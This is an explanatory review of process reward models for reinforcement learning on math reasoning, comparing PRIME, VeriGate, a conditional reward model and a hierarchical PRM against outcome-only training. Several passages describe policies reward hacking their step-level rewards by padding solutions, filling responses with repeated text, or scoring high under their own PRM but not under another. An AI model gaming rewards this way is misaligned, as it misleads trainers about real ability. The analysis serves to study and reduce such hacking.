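PRIME needs an outcome reward. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes PRIME as limited to tasks with a binary outcome. That seems too strict, since Cui and colleagues' programming reward was the share of tests passed. The 2025 paper trains a similar PRM for agents on pairs of better and worse attempts at the same task, which requires only a ranking.

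### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* gives the PRM a smaller role. For each prompt, the system samples a group of responses and checks their answers. If some are right and some wrong, it trains with ordinary GRPO on the answer checks. The PRM's scores determine the advantages only if all the answers are wrong, which would otherwise leave GRPO with no training signal.

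After one pass of GRPO through the MATH problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model still produced no correct response to 39.9% of the prompts. On DAPO-MATH, a harder collection, the figure was 78.2%.

In an all-wrong group, VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its own score and those of all later steps, then standardises:

advantage = (sum from this step on − average of all such sums in the group)/(their standard deviation)

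*VeriGate* proves that adding the same amount to all these sums, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, leaves the advantages unchanged. A policy therefore can't gain from a habit that shifts every sum equally, but padding shifts them unequally. For example, suppose one wrong solution has step scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and another has five steps of 0.9 followed by one of 0.2. The short solution's steps get advantages of −0.58 and −1.15, while the long one's get 1.73, 1.15, 0.58, 0, −0.58 and −1.15. Training therefore discourages the opening 0.9 step in the short solution and strongly encourages it in the long one.

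The other weakness is that the method relies on the PRM for the hardest prompts, where the PRM is least accurate. The PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH problems, but on DAPO-MATH many correct solutions got low scores.

The main protection is that answer checks take over whenever at least one of the policy's attempts in a group is correct. Tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy show how much this gate contributes. The table averages the published results on six mathematics benchmarks.

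| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, answer checks only | 24.8% |
| Dr.GRPO, answer checks only | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, no gate | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, with gate | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, no gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, with gate | 27.8% |

Adding the gate raised accuracy by 16.7 points with the product of step scores and by 6.1 points with VeriGate's credit rule. With the gate, the two rules differed by only 1.1 points. This suggests that when to use the PRM's scores matters more than how to turn them into credit.

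The paper's abstract reports improvements of about 20% for this policy and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These are averages of relative gains; the improvements over GRPO are 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. About 70% of the larger policy's 12% comes from solving three AIME problems instead of two.

*VeriGate* also used a second PRM, Math-Shepherd's, to check for reward hacking on a set of hard problems. The policy trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.508 under the PRM it was trained against but only 0.033 under Math-Shepherd's. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.201 and 0.142 respectively. This is good evidence of less reward hacking but weaker evidence of better reasoning, because both policies answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly.

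### Making the step rewards add up to the outcome

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build the connection to the answer into the PRM itself. Their conditional reward model estimates h(t), the probability that a solution goes irrecoverably wrong at step t, given that it has not done so already. The probability of a correct answer is then the product of 1 − h(t) over all the steps, and the reward is

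reward for step t = ln(1 − h(t))

The rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability of a correct answer. For the correct and padded solutions from the previous section, suppose the PRM's scores equal 1 − h.

| Solution | Step rewards | Total | Estimated chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, three steps | −0.11, −0.11, −0.22 | −0.43 | 65% |
| Padded, eight steps | −0.11 for seven steps, −2.30 for the mistake | −3.04 | 5% |

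No step can score above zero, so padding can't raise the total, but leaving steps out can. The single empty sentence that defeated the Qwen PRM would score close to zero, the highest possible total, unless the model has learned that a response without an answer is a failure.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping, using the logarithm of the chance of success as the potential. But they don't set the potential to 0 at the end of the response, so the shaping guarantee does not cover errors in the total reward.

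The training loss has one term for correct solutions and two for wrong ones:

- For a correct solution, the loss is −ln S, where S is the estimated probability of a correct answer.
- For a wrong solution, one term is −ln(1 − S).
- The other term is −ln of the probability that the first irrecoverable error was at the labelled step.

The labels came from Math-Shepherd's sampled continuations. The location term improved accuracy substantially. When the model chose from 128 solutions to each MATH problem, accuracy was 38.2% without location labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 56.6% with all of them. This is probably because final answers constrain only the product, so the model can assign all the risk to one arbitrary step. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues found that adding step labels did not improve their implicit PRM, so their value seems to depend on the form of the PRM.

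Zhang, Shan and colleagues then trained policies from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table averages their results on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Step reward | Without answer checks | With answer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | 36.9% | – |
| PURE (minimum-based credit) | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| PRIME | – | 44.5% |
| Conditional reward model | 48.5% | 49.7% |

With the standard PRM, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the policy filled its responses with repeated text. One solution about an arithmetic sequence ended by repeating "Sum of the first 9 terms" on line after line. Runs with the conditional model did not show this failure.

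A score of 48.5% without any answer check is strong, but small tests contribute a lot to it. On AIME 2024, the policy got 13 problems right (43.3%) without answer checks and 10 (33.3%) with them. An accurate check is unlikely to have made it miss three more problems, so differences of this size are probably chance. The results table also has no row for training on answer checks alone, although one chart's caption describes the conditional model as on a par with a model trained that way.

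### Errors that a later step corrects

By definition, the conditional model should penalise only irrecoverable errors. But if it gives a recoverable error a low probability, the product of the probabilities stays low even if a later step corrects the error. In *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) address corrections through the training labels. They train a PRM on single steps from PRM800K and on pairs of consecutive steps merged into one.

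A merged pair counts as positive if its second step is positive, and as negative otherwise. In the earlier problem about multiples of 3, the third step gave a wrong sum and the fourth corrected it, so together they form a positive pair. The first two steps form a negative pair, although both are true, because the second makes no progress. Wang, Jiang and colleagues label unproductive steps negative to encourage concise solutions.

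After training, the model still scores one step at a time. In the test, a 72-billion-parameter model proposed several next steps and the trained model scored each one. The highest-scoring step was kept, and the process was repeated until the solution was complete. An outcome reward model instead chose among complete solutions.

| Candidates | Outcome reward model | Standard PRM | Hierarchical model |
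|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.2% | 70.0% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 65.5% | 61.1% | 74.4% |
| 24 | 63.3% | 57.7% | 80.0% |

As the number of candidates grew, accuracy rose with the hierarchical model but fell with the standard PRM, the pattern over-optimisation produces in search. The percentages are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests the test had only 90 problems, but the hierarchical model's lead of 20 problems at 24 candidates is still substantial. Its advantage was smaller when both models learned from sampled labels instead of human ones. Choosing among 512 candidates on MATH problems, the hierarchical model reached 73.6% and the standard PRM 68.8%, and on GSM8K the gap was under one percentage point.

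Wang, Jiang and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning because they lacked the computing power, so it is unknown whether the merged labels would make a PRM harder for a policy to exploit. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of correcting errors, since merging added about 30% more training examples in the version with sampled labels.

### Comparisons with answer checks alone

A step-level reward is worth using only if it beats well-tuned training on final answers. The evidence that it does varies a lot between the four designs.

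| Method | Outcome-only run for comparison | Lead in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME, 7 billion parameters | Same algorithm and number of steps | 4.1 points |
| VeriGate, 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO, Dr.GRPO and DAPO | 3.0, 1.2 and 3.2 points |
| VeriGate, 7 billion parameters | GRPO | 1.6 points |
| Conditional reward model | None in the results table | Unknown |
| Hierarchical model | No reinforcement learning | Unknown |

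PRIME's comparison is well matched, since the two runs differ mainly in the step rewards. But identical settings may suit one method better than the other, and Cui and colleagues do not show that their settings were the best ones for the outcome-only run. The most demanding comparison was for VeriGate's smaller policy, which was tested against Dr.GRPO and DAPO, both attempts to improve on GRPO. Dr.GRPO, which corrects a bias in GRPO, scored 1.8 points higher than GRPO without a PRM. That is more than half of VeriGate's lead over GRPO, and Dr.GRPO did better than VeriGate on AIME and MATH.

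A fair comparison would also equalise computation. An outcome-only run could use the computation that would have gone to the PRM to sample more responses per problem, which reduces the number of groups with no correct answer. For a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, raising the group size from 8 to 32 cuts the chance of an all-wrong group from 66% to 19%.
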